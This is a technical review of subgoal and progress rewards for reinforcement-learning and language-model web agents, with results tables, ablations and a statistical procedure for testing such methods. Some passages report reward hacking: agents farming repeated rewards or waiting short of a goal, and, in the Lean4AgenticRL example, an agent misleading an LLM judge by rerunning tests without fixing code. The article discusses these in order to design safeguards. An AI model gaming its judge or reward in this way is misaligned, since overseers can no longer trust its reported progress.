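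Wang and colleagues also varied the number of subgoals. Going from three to six raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87 and precision from 0.73 to 0.85, but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56, since an agent has more chances to miss one. They did not report training agents on each version, so six subgoals may not work better as a reward, even though they were the better predictor.

### What the progress reward added

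The fairest comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that trains web agents on the final outcome and generates new tasks from the agent's failures. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with each method for six rounds, starting both times from a copy that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite, a checked selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and on the full set of 812.

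| Training of Gemma 3 12B | 165 tasks | 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| WebRL | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| MiRA | 43.0% | 30.4% |

MiRA's lead on the smaller set is about 13 tasks. The larger set is a bigger sample, but it contains the same kinds of websites, so it doesn't show that the agent can handle unfamiliar sites. The model solved 6.4% of the 165 tasks before any of this training and 43.0% after it. Two thirds of that improvement came from imitation, before subgoals were introduced.

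The evidence from a second model is weaker. With Llama 3.1 8B, MiRA scored 41.2% (standard error 1.2 points) and WebRL scored 38.8% (standard error 1.1 points), so the difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% comes from testing the model that WebRL's developers released. They reported 42.4% under their own testing conditions, which is higher than MiRA's score.

MiRA also scored far above GPT-4o (13.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (23.0%), neither of which had trained on these websites. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these comparisons don't show how MiRA would rank today.

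WebRL and MiRA differ in more than subgoals, so an ablation gives better evidence of what the progress reward contributed than a direct comparison does. Without the potential critic, MiRA leveled off at about 35%, the same as WebRL. But removing or replacing other parts also eliminated most of the gain. MiRA reached about 33% with a different rule for updating the model, and about 37% without the whole-attempt part of the target. The progress reward seems to be necessary for the full improvement but not sufficient. Each result is an average of three runs.

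The ablation removes all progress information, so it can't show that the content of the subgoals mattered. On a successful attempt, the progress label rises from 0 to 1 whatever the subgoals are. A critic could learn to predict *t*/*T*, the fraction of a successful attempt that has passed, without any subgoals or checker. In the invoice example, the two labels are never more than 0.25 apart. Training an agent with this simpler critic would test whether Gemini's subgoals add anything, but Wang and colleagues report no such experiment. The critic also began by learning from other agents' successful attempts, which gave it information that WebRL did not have.

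Training with MiRA changed how agents failed. The rate at which they got stuck fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, as one would hope from a reward for progress, but the rate at which they stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues regard this as progress because the agents now reach the end of the task. They also point out that rewarding successful endings encourages agents to finish while still uncertain, and that the model judging success often checks the final page but not the details of the answer.

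The method also needs some initial success. The critic learns only from successful attempts, and the progress reward gives little guidance to an agent that cannot reach even the first subgoal. The method is therefore much better suited to an agent that already solves 31% of its tasks than to one that has yet to earn a reward.

### Too much weight on progress

Wang and colleagues varied the weight on the progress reward in a separate experiment, whose success rates are not comparable with the 43.0% from the full training run.

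| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

A weight of 0.5 gave a lower success rate than no progress reward at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to agents pursuing progress instead of finishing the task. Discounting may be part of the reason. With MiRA's discount factor of 0.9, the task reward in the ten-step example is worth only 0.39 at the start, because it arrives on the last step. The progress rewards arrive earlier and are worth 0.21 with α = 0.3. With α = 0.8 they would be worth 0.57, more than the task reward.

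The useful range of weights appears to be narrow, but its limits are uncertain because there are no results between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.3 and 0.5. Judging the same attempts again can shift a success rate by one or two points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The tasks used to choose the weight also came from WebArena-Lite, the source of the main result, so the choice may have favored MiRA slightly.

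Using separate critics for the task reward and the progress reward also improved the success rate, which was 36.4%, compared with 32.8% for a single critic trained on both. The single critic was also worse at predicting which attempts would succeed.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged at any weight, but Wang and colleagues state that this guarantee does not apply to MiRA, for two reasons. First, MiRA's formula omits the discount factor in front of *P*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>). With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the standard formula would subtract 0.024 from an agent's reward for each step it waits at a progress of 0.8, while MiRA subtracts nothing. Second, *V* predicts only the final outcome while *G*<sub>t</sub> includes progress rewards, so their difference does not correctly measure an action's advantage in either the original task or one with shaped rewards.

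MiRA also lets the agent keep its progress reward when an attempt ends. An agent that meets three of four subgoals and then gives up keeps about 0.225 before discounting, whereas the standard method cancels the reward by setting the final potential to zero. In the first version of *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, posted in March 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that using subgoals only as auxiliary rewards "guarantees" that they won't bias the agent against the real objective. They dropped this claim in the November version and wrote that the weight should be tuned by experiment.

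They suggest withdrawing the progress reward gradually, so that the final agent depends only on the task reward. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a related design for agents that operate mobile phones, in which the weight on milestones changes over time. The risk, as with PIES, is removing the reward too soon.

### Other measures of progress

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms rather than language models. Before training, GPT-4o writes a program that divides the task into subtasks, identifies the current subtask from the robot's state, and returns a number Φ(*s*) for overall progress. The reward is the change in Φ, in the standard potential-based form that keeps the discount factor, plus a bonus for success.

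The program can read the positions of the gripper and the objects directly, so no language model has to check subgoals during training. Web pages don't provide these measurements, so MiRA needs a checker and a learned critic.

In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the potential-based reward with Φ(*s*) itself on every step, the mistake that Marklund and colleagues call conflation. The success rate rose at first and then fell, even as the total reward per episode kept increasing, possibly because the robot could earn reward by waiting. An arm that holds an object just short of its target, at a progress of 0.9, earns 0.9 on every step. With γ = 0.99, the potential-based reward for the same behavior is −0.009 per step.

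With the potential-based reward, the robots succeeded nearly every time on two difficult tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, while the other methods tested succeeded less than 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds per task. Performance fell considerably when they replaced their reward with one written by experts, so the gain did not come only from telling the robot which subtask it was on.

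The same approach could work when a language model scores progress directly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a model's score for each state and subgoal as the potential and proves that bad scores can slow learning but cannot change which policies are best.

Researchers can also measure progress without subgoals. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward a language model according to how much each exchange changes the probability it assigns to the correct solution. If asking a customer a question raises that probability from 10% to 30%, the model earns a reward. Training requires a known correct solution, but the task doesn't have to be divided into steps. Auzina and colleagues report consistently better results than with rewards for the final outcome alone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*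 (2026) instead derives a progress score for each step by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. The score matched or beat those of reward models trained for the purpose, and it required no labels for individual steps.

### Models that write their own subgoals

In 2026, several groups trained language models to propose their own subgoals. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both manager and worker. On each turn, the model either keeps its current subgoal or writes a new one, then chooses an action. In a household task, it might keep the subgoal "clean the cup" for several turns before switching to "put the cup in the cabinet".

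The model earns nothing for reaching a subgoal. HiPER instead uses the task reward to estimate how good each decision was. Let *V*<sub>high</sub>(*s*) be the return the model can expect if it picks a new subgoal now, and *V*<sub>low</sub>(*s*, *g*) the return if it continues with subgoal *g*. The learning signal for the decision to keep or switch is

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta) \left[ V_{\text{high}}(s) - V_{\text{low}}(s, g) \right]$$

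where *q* is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability it gave to switching. Suppose switching is worth 0.7, continuing is worth 0.5, and β is 0.2. A switch gets a signal of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which makes switching more likely in similar situations. Keeping the subgoal gets −0.04.

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They also gave the subgoal prompt to flat training methods, which separates the effect of writing subgoals from that of HiPER's credit assignment. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task, and GiGPO also compares individual steps.

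| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not tested | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, so the PPO row is the most informative. Writing subgoals raised PPO's success by 13 points, and HiPER's credit method added another 14. The subgoal prompt hurt the untrained model and did not help GRPO, so the benefit of writing subgoals depended on how the model learned from them. GiGPO with the same prompt came within about four points of HiPER, but that difference is uncertain because there were three seeds and GiGPO's results had a spread of 3.6 points.

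HiPER can still collapse as learned options do, when each option lasts for a single action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models with HiPER. By the end of training, their 0.6-billion-parameter model was replacing a subgoal after one turn on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. Peng and colleagues had seen switching stabilize in their larger models.

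Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added a small penalty for switching subgoals after a single turn and another for keeping a subgoal too long, using eight turns as a guide. The penalties apply only to the decision to keep or switch, not to the task reward or the choice of actions. Replacements after one turn fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. Taking the best checkpoint of each run, the success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the ALFWorld gain runs from 0.2 to 16 points. A second model had a larger gain in ALFWorld, from 28.6% to 52.1%. These results suggest that how long a model keeps its own subgoals matters, although neither experiment tested whether the subgoals were good.

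*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes one step closer to MiRA by giving feedback on the subgoals themselves. The model proposes each subgoal and judges when it has completed it, so it could grade itself too generously, as models did in other experiments. *HIPIF* avoids this by giving no reward for completing a subgoal. Fixed rules subtract reward when a subgoal mentions an object that isn't there, when the model repeats an action and gets the same response, or when its output has the wrong format. In a successful attempt, the rules also penalize any subgoal that ended with a message such as "Nothing happens". A false claim of completion brings no direct reward, though it can make the model move on too soon.

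*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example of how positive rewards can fail. If a language model judge rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code, the agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The remedy, similar to that of Diao and colleagues, is to use automatic checks that subtract reward for pointless repetition and never add any.

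None of these experiments compares a model's own subgoals with those of a stronger model under the same reward, so they don't show how much MiRA depends on Gemini. *Self-Credit* (2026) instead has the model identify important steps after taking them. As the model summarizes its work during a long search task, it cites the turns it rates as critical. Training then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task and adjusts their weight accordingly. The citations determine which steps get extra credit, but whether an attempt counts as a success still depends on its final outcome.

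## Comparing the cases, and a procedure for testing subgoals

The systems and experiments so far differ in who chose the subgoals, what earned a reward, and how carefully the researchers ruled out other explanations for their results.

| Case | Who proposed the subgoals | What earned the intrinsic reward | Tie to the task | Main controls | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | People built the list of objects, and a manager chose from it | Reaching the chosen object | Manager learned from the task reward | Earlier agents without the list | 400 points in a game where DQN scored 0 |
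| HIRO | A manager, every *c* steps | Getting close to the target state | Manager learned from the task reward | Flat agent; targets in a learned representation; no relabeling | 66–99% success, with almost no progress by the flat agent |
| AMIGo | A teacher network | Changing the chosen tile | Teacher and student both received the task reward too | Novelty bonuses; teacher without parts of its reward | Sometimes solved two tasks that no other method solved |
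| Asymmetric self-play | Alice | Repeating or undoing Alice's task quickly | Self-play alternated with the task | Alice acting at random | Fewer task episodes needed, with much less benefit from a random Alice |
| Pac-Man | People | Eating food or surviving | Added to the task reward | The same agent without the extra reward | Food sped up learning, and survival greatly slowed it |
| Two-room maze | People | Stopping in the doorway | Planner used the task reward alone | No option; an option that ignored penalties | Only the option that counted penalties sped up planning |
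| Bicycle and three-state example | People | Progress toward the goal | Changed the reward the agent trained on | Exact calculation, for the three states only | The best policy could be to circle or wait |
| Television in a maze | No explicit subgoals | Errors in predicting the next view | Added to the task reward | No television; task reward alone | The television drastically slowed learning |
| Metoyer's three needs | People | Relieving a need | Added to the task reward, with a cap | Same seeds without the reset; task reward alone; one payment per event | 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset, 2 of 80 with it |
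| Explore & Exploit | A random process | Reaching a random position | A separate policy learned the task | HIRO; shadow agent; multi-step returns | About as good as HIRO on three of four tasks |
| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A rise in predicted progress | Added to the task reward, with a weight of 0.3 | WebRL with matched training; no progress reward | 43.0% success, compared with 35.1% for WebRL |

The clearest benefits came from events that people already knew to be on the way to the goal, such as eating food in Pac-Man or picking up the key in DoorKey. There is less evidence that agents can choose useful subgoals themselves. Only two of these cases compare a learned proposer with a random one, and their results differ. A trained Alice was much more useful than a random one, whereas random positions served the ant about as well as HIRO's manager on most tasks. The second comparison is loose,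 because the two ant agents also differed in other ways. The results may differ because a learned proposer helps more when few of the possible subgoals are useful. Almost any position on the floor gives the ant useful practice, while a random Alice rarely changes several objects in a row.

The intrinsic reward did the most harm in the Pac-Man, bicycle and television cases and in Metoyer's runs with the reset. In all four, a single policy was trained on the combined intrinsic and task rewards and could trigger the intrinsic reward repeatedly. AMIGo and MiRA also combined the rewards and improved, so combining them is not always harmful. But when the weight on MiRA's progress reward was too large, MiRA did worse than it did without that reward.

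### Seven steps

An agent with subgoals usually has other advantages, such as more frequent rewards, extra networks, more varied practice or help from a larger model. The steps below test these one at a time.

| Step | What to do | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score every agent on the task outcome alone | The agent only got better at collecting its own reward |
| 2 | Train a flat agent with the same data and compute, including what the proposer used | Any agent would have improved with those resources |
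| 3 | Switch off the subgoal reward and keep everything else | The gain came from extra networks, inputs or practice tasks |
| 4 | Replace the subgoals with random or shuffled ones | Any frequent reward or varied practice would have worked |
| 5 | Pay for each subgoal only once per episode | The effect came from repeated payments |
| 6 | Give the flat agent multi-step returns and the subgoal agent's experience | The gain came from faster credit assignment or better data, which a flat agent could also use |
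| 7 | Remove the intrinsic reward late in training | The final behavior depends on the extra reward |

### Scoring the task

Training raises the intrinsic reward whether or not the agent gets better at the task, so that reward cannot be used as the score. Metoyer's agents with the reset collected over 90% of the available intrinsic reward but almost never learned the task.

A score can also be circular in less obvious ways. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a language model that operates websites to correct specific mistakes. A second model picked the test screens, supplied the correct actions for training, and determined which answers counted as correct, so high scores on this test show that the agent learned to imitate the second model. Sahu and Pandey therefore also ran complete tasks and checked the site's database. On a copy of LinkedIn, the trained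 agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original agent in 0 of 15. The correction did not lead to success on tasks that had another obstacle besides the corrected mistake.

Researchers also need to decide in advance which version of the agent to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared scoring an agent at the end of training with taking its best score during training. On a set of 26 Atari games, this choice affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

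### A fair flat agent

MiRA and WebRL started from the same model and trained for the same number of rounds, but Wang and colleagues also used attempts at 1,237 tasks to prepare MiRA's progress critic, and Gemini to write and check subgoals. A full MiRA run took about 580 GPU-hours, including preparing the critic but not running Gemini. A stricter comparison would give WebRL the same additional resources for more attempts or a larger model.

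Only training requires Gemini and the critics. The finished agent read a median of 82,000 tokens per task, compared with 86,000 for WebRL's agent.

Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance, data and compute. An agent that does better on one of these may be using more of another, so a fair test holds two fixed and compares the third. Both agents should also get the same number of tuning trials.

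### Testing the subgoals themselves

When the subgoal reward is off, the proposer should still choose subgoals and the agent should still receive them. In MiRA, subgoals affect the agent only through the reward, so setting its weight to zero removes their influence. In HiPER, the subgoals are also part of the model's input text, so they can help even without a reward for reaching them.

If a worker learns only from subgoal rewards, removing them leaves it with nothing to learn from. It can instead train on the task reward while still receiving the subgoal as input, as one agent in the rooms experiment did.

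Different ways of replacing the subgoals test different things. Drawing subgoals at random from the proposer's own list tests whether its choices matter. Giving each task another task's subgoals tests whether the subgoals need to fit the task. Putting the right subgoals in the wrong order tests whether the order matters. For MiRA, researchers could swap subgoals between tasks on the same website, and separately test the simpler critic that predicts only elapsed time.

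The random subgoals should yield about as much intrinsic reward as the proposer's subgoals they replace. If the agent reaches 60% of the proposer's subgoals but only 5% of the random ones, it receives 12 times as much reward from the proposer's, which alone could explain a difference in learning. One solution is to draw random subgoals only from those the agent reaches about 60% of the time. This matching also removes any advantage the proposer gets from judging difficulty, so the unmatched version is worth running too.

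Even random subgoals can contain human knowledge. In Explore & Exploit, Nachum and colleagues limited random subgoals to positions on the floor and drew them from a process that drifts instead of jumping from place to place. If random subgoals do as well as chosen ones, having subgoals may still help, but there is no reason to use a proposer.

Rewarding each subgoal only once tests whether repeated rewards affect performance. If performance rises, the agent was probably repeating subgoals just to collect the rewards. If nothing changes, as when Metoyer's agents still solved every run, repeated rewards did not cause the gain. The agent's input should show which subgoals it has already collected. Otherwise, situations that look identical to the agent will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not.

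### Borrowed experience and late removal

The comparison should include four flat agents: one with only multi-step returns, one with only borrowed experience, one with both, and one with neither. In the shadow experiment, the agent with only multi-step returns achieved almost nothing, so testing only the combination would not have shown how much depended on the borrowed experience.

To keep successful attempts out of the shared data, the experimenter can share only what the subgoal agent collected before it first solved the task. If the flat agent then does equally well, the benefit probably came from exploration. If it does worse, the test is less informative, because the early data may not have contained enough to learn from.

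To test late removal, researchers can copy the agent after, say, 80% of training, then continue training one copy with the intrinsic reward and the other without it. If both do equally well, the final policy doesn't need the reward. If the copy without it does better, the reward was distorting the agent's behavior.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret. The agent may still have needed help exploring, as in the PIES experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, or its value estimates may still include rewards that have been removed. In the second case, performance should recover as the estimates adjust. Keeping separate value estimates for the task reward and the intrinsic reward avoids the second problem.

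### Three measures of learning

The number of steps to a threshold measures how quickly an agent reaches a chosen success rate. The area under the learning curve reflects its average success throughout training. Final success is its success rate when training ends. These measures can rank the same agents differently.

Suppose agent A fails for 1 million steps and then succeeds 80% of the time, while agent B fails for 2 million steps and then always succeeds.

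| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to 50% success | 1 million | 2 million |
| Steps to 90% success | Never | 2 million |
| Area over 4 million steps | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Area over 10 million steps | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Final success | 80% | 100% |

A has the larger area under its curve if training stops before 6 million steps, and B does if training continues past that point. Researchers who set the threshold or the length of training after seeing the curves can therefore choose whether A or B scores better.

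The measures also give different results in real experiments. Metoyer's agents solved DoorKey in every run, both without a reset and with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but the area was 0.901 without a reset and 0.601 with the penalty.

Leaving out runs that never reach the threshold makes an unreliable method look fast. Taking the median over all runs, with these counted as longer than the full training budget, avoids this.

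An average can hide that runs fall into two groups. In one of Sahu and Pandey's tests, five training runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Their average, 0.53, is not close to any of them. The simplest remedy is to publish every run's score.

For results across many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median. They also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, because different averages can rank algorithms differently. However, the interquartile mean works poorly for sparse-reward tasks when success is rare. AMIGo succeeded in one of five runs on the hardest maze, and dropping the highest and lowest scores would reduce its average to zero.

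### How many runs

Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers typically ran each algorithm 3 to 10 times per task. To see whether this was enough, they ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Comparing median scores reliably took about 50 to 100 runs. On another benchmark, many published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen task.

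The number of runs needed depends on σ, the standard deviation of the score between runs, and Δ, the improvement to be detected. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that each method needs 16 runs to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Variation between checkpoints of a single run can't stand in for σ.

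Following all seven steps this way requires about seven trained systems. At 16 MiRA-sized runs each, they would use roughly 65,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,000 for the whole MiRA project. If that exceeds the budget, it makes sense to start with two tests, one with the reward switched off and one with random subgoals, or to run the full set on a smaller model.

A new random seed may not be enough to make runs independent. In Sahu and Pandey's hardest case, the choice of training data accounted for 48% of the variation between results, while the seed never accounted for more than 10% in any case they analyzed. Each repetition should therefore collect new data and, if a language model proposes the subgoals, ask it for a new set. Otherwise the experiment repeatedly tests a single list of subgoals, which may be unusually good or bad. Sahu and Pandey estimate that with as much variation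 as they found, a typical published improvement from a single run would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

### Confidence intervals

A standard 95% confidence interval for the average of *n* runs, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

$$\bar{X} \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs and *t* is 2.78 for five runs. For the five scores above, this runs from 0.05 to 1.02. The upper end is impossible, because no score can exceed 1, and the formula suits two separate groups of scores badly. But the width correctly suggests that five runs settle very little. Sahu and Pandey give a much narrower interval, 0.44 to 0.63, because they pooled 105 test results as if each were independent, although they came from only five trained agents.

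Bootstrap intervals make fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. A program draws new samples from the existing runs thousands of times, recalculates the average each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of those averages. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals work well with 10 runs but are too narrow with 3.

More runs usually narrow the interval, but an interval can also be narrow by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds in each of eight environments. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three happened to produce similar scores.

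When the result is a count of successful runs, even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the true success rate. If 20 of 20 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 83% to 100%. If 11 of 20 succeed, it is 32% to 77%.

Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison more precise. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), every version of the agent used the same 50 seeds, and the analysis averaged the 50 differences between matching runs. Pairing helps only if the same seed makes both agents do unusually well or badly. Large models trained on graphics processors can give different results even with the same seed, so pairing their runs may help little.

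### Fixing the analysis in advance

Seven controls, three measures and several possible stopping points give researchers many chances to find a favorable result. If seven independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 30%. Holm's method corrects for this by testing the smallest *p*-value against 0.05/7, then the next against 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply this correction to every comparison, not just those a researcher wants to report. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report the size of each improvement with an interval rather than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant".

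Pre-registration means recording the predictions, measures and tests before running the experiment. In the later rounds, Metoyer also published a digital fingerprint of each plan so that readers can check that the released file matches it. No outside service recorded the fingerprints, so readers must rely on Metoyer for the dates. Depositing each plan with a public registry would provide an independent record of its date.

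A plan written in advance can still contain a bad measure. Metoyer's rule for identifying farming twice flagged agents that had never learned the task, because they picked up objects many times by chance in long episodes. Metoyer changed the rule for the next round and published the correction. A plan for testing subgoals should at least specify the task score, the length of training, the number of runs, the controls, and the result that would count against the subgoals.

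### MiRA's lead in standard errors

MiRA solved 43.0% of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks and WebRL 35.1%, a gap of 7.9 percentage points. As a first estimate, treat the tasks as independent and the two systems' results as unrelated. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.430 \times 0.570 + 0.351 \times 0.649}{165}} \approx 0.054$$

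or 5.4 points. The gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 18.4 points. On all 812 tasks, the gap is 6.4 points and the standard error is 2.2, so the gap is about 2.9 standard errors, with an interval from 2.1 to 10.7. The smaller gap is the stronger evidence because it comes from nearly five times as many tasks. The two results are not independent confirmations, since the 165 tasks are a subset of the 812.

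Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis would be better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends one whenever two models answer the same questions. If MiRA alone solves *b* tasks and WebRL alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference *b* − *c* is

$$\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

MiRA solved 71 of the 165 tasks and WebRL solved 58, so *b* − *c* is 13. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 79 tasks, and the gap would be 1.5 standard errors, as before. If they differed on only 33 tasks, with MiRA alone solving 23 and WebRL alone solving 10, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors. The gap passes the usual threshold of 1.96 if the results differ on about 45 tasks or fewer. Wang and colleagues report only totals, so the actual number of tasks on which the results differ is unknown.

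*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models. On a programming test of 164 questions, almost the same size as WebArena-Lite, the smallest detectable gap was typically 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging many answers to each question lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. If web agents follow the same pattern, pairing would put MiRA's lead at about 2.0 standard errors on the 165 tasks and 4.0 on the 812.

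Similarity between tasks, however, increases the standard error. Many WebArena tasks are variations on a shared template, so an agent that can solve one can often solve the others. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. If the same adjustment made the standard error of MiRA's unpaired lead on the 812 tasks 1.5 times as large, that lead would fall from 2.9 standard errors to 1.9.

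None of these calculations includes variation between training runs. Suppose each method's true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each, the total standard error on the 812 tasks is

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

and MiRA's lead is only 1.3 standard errors. With five runs of each, the training part shrinks by a factor of √5, the total falls to 2.9 points, and the same lead is 2.2 standard errors. Wang and colleagues mention five seeds for their main results but give no spread between runs for either Gemma system. Their standard error for WebRL's Llama score can reflect only repeated testing, not repeated training, because all the tests used one released model.
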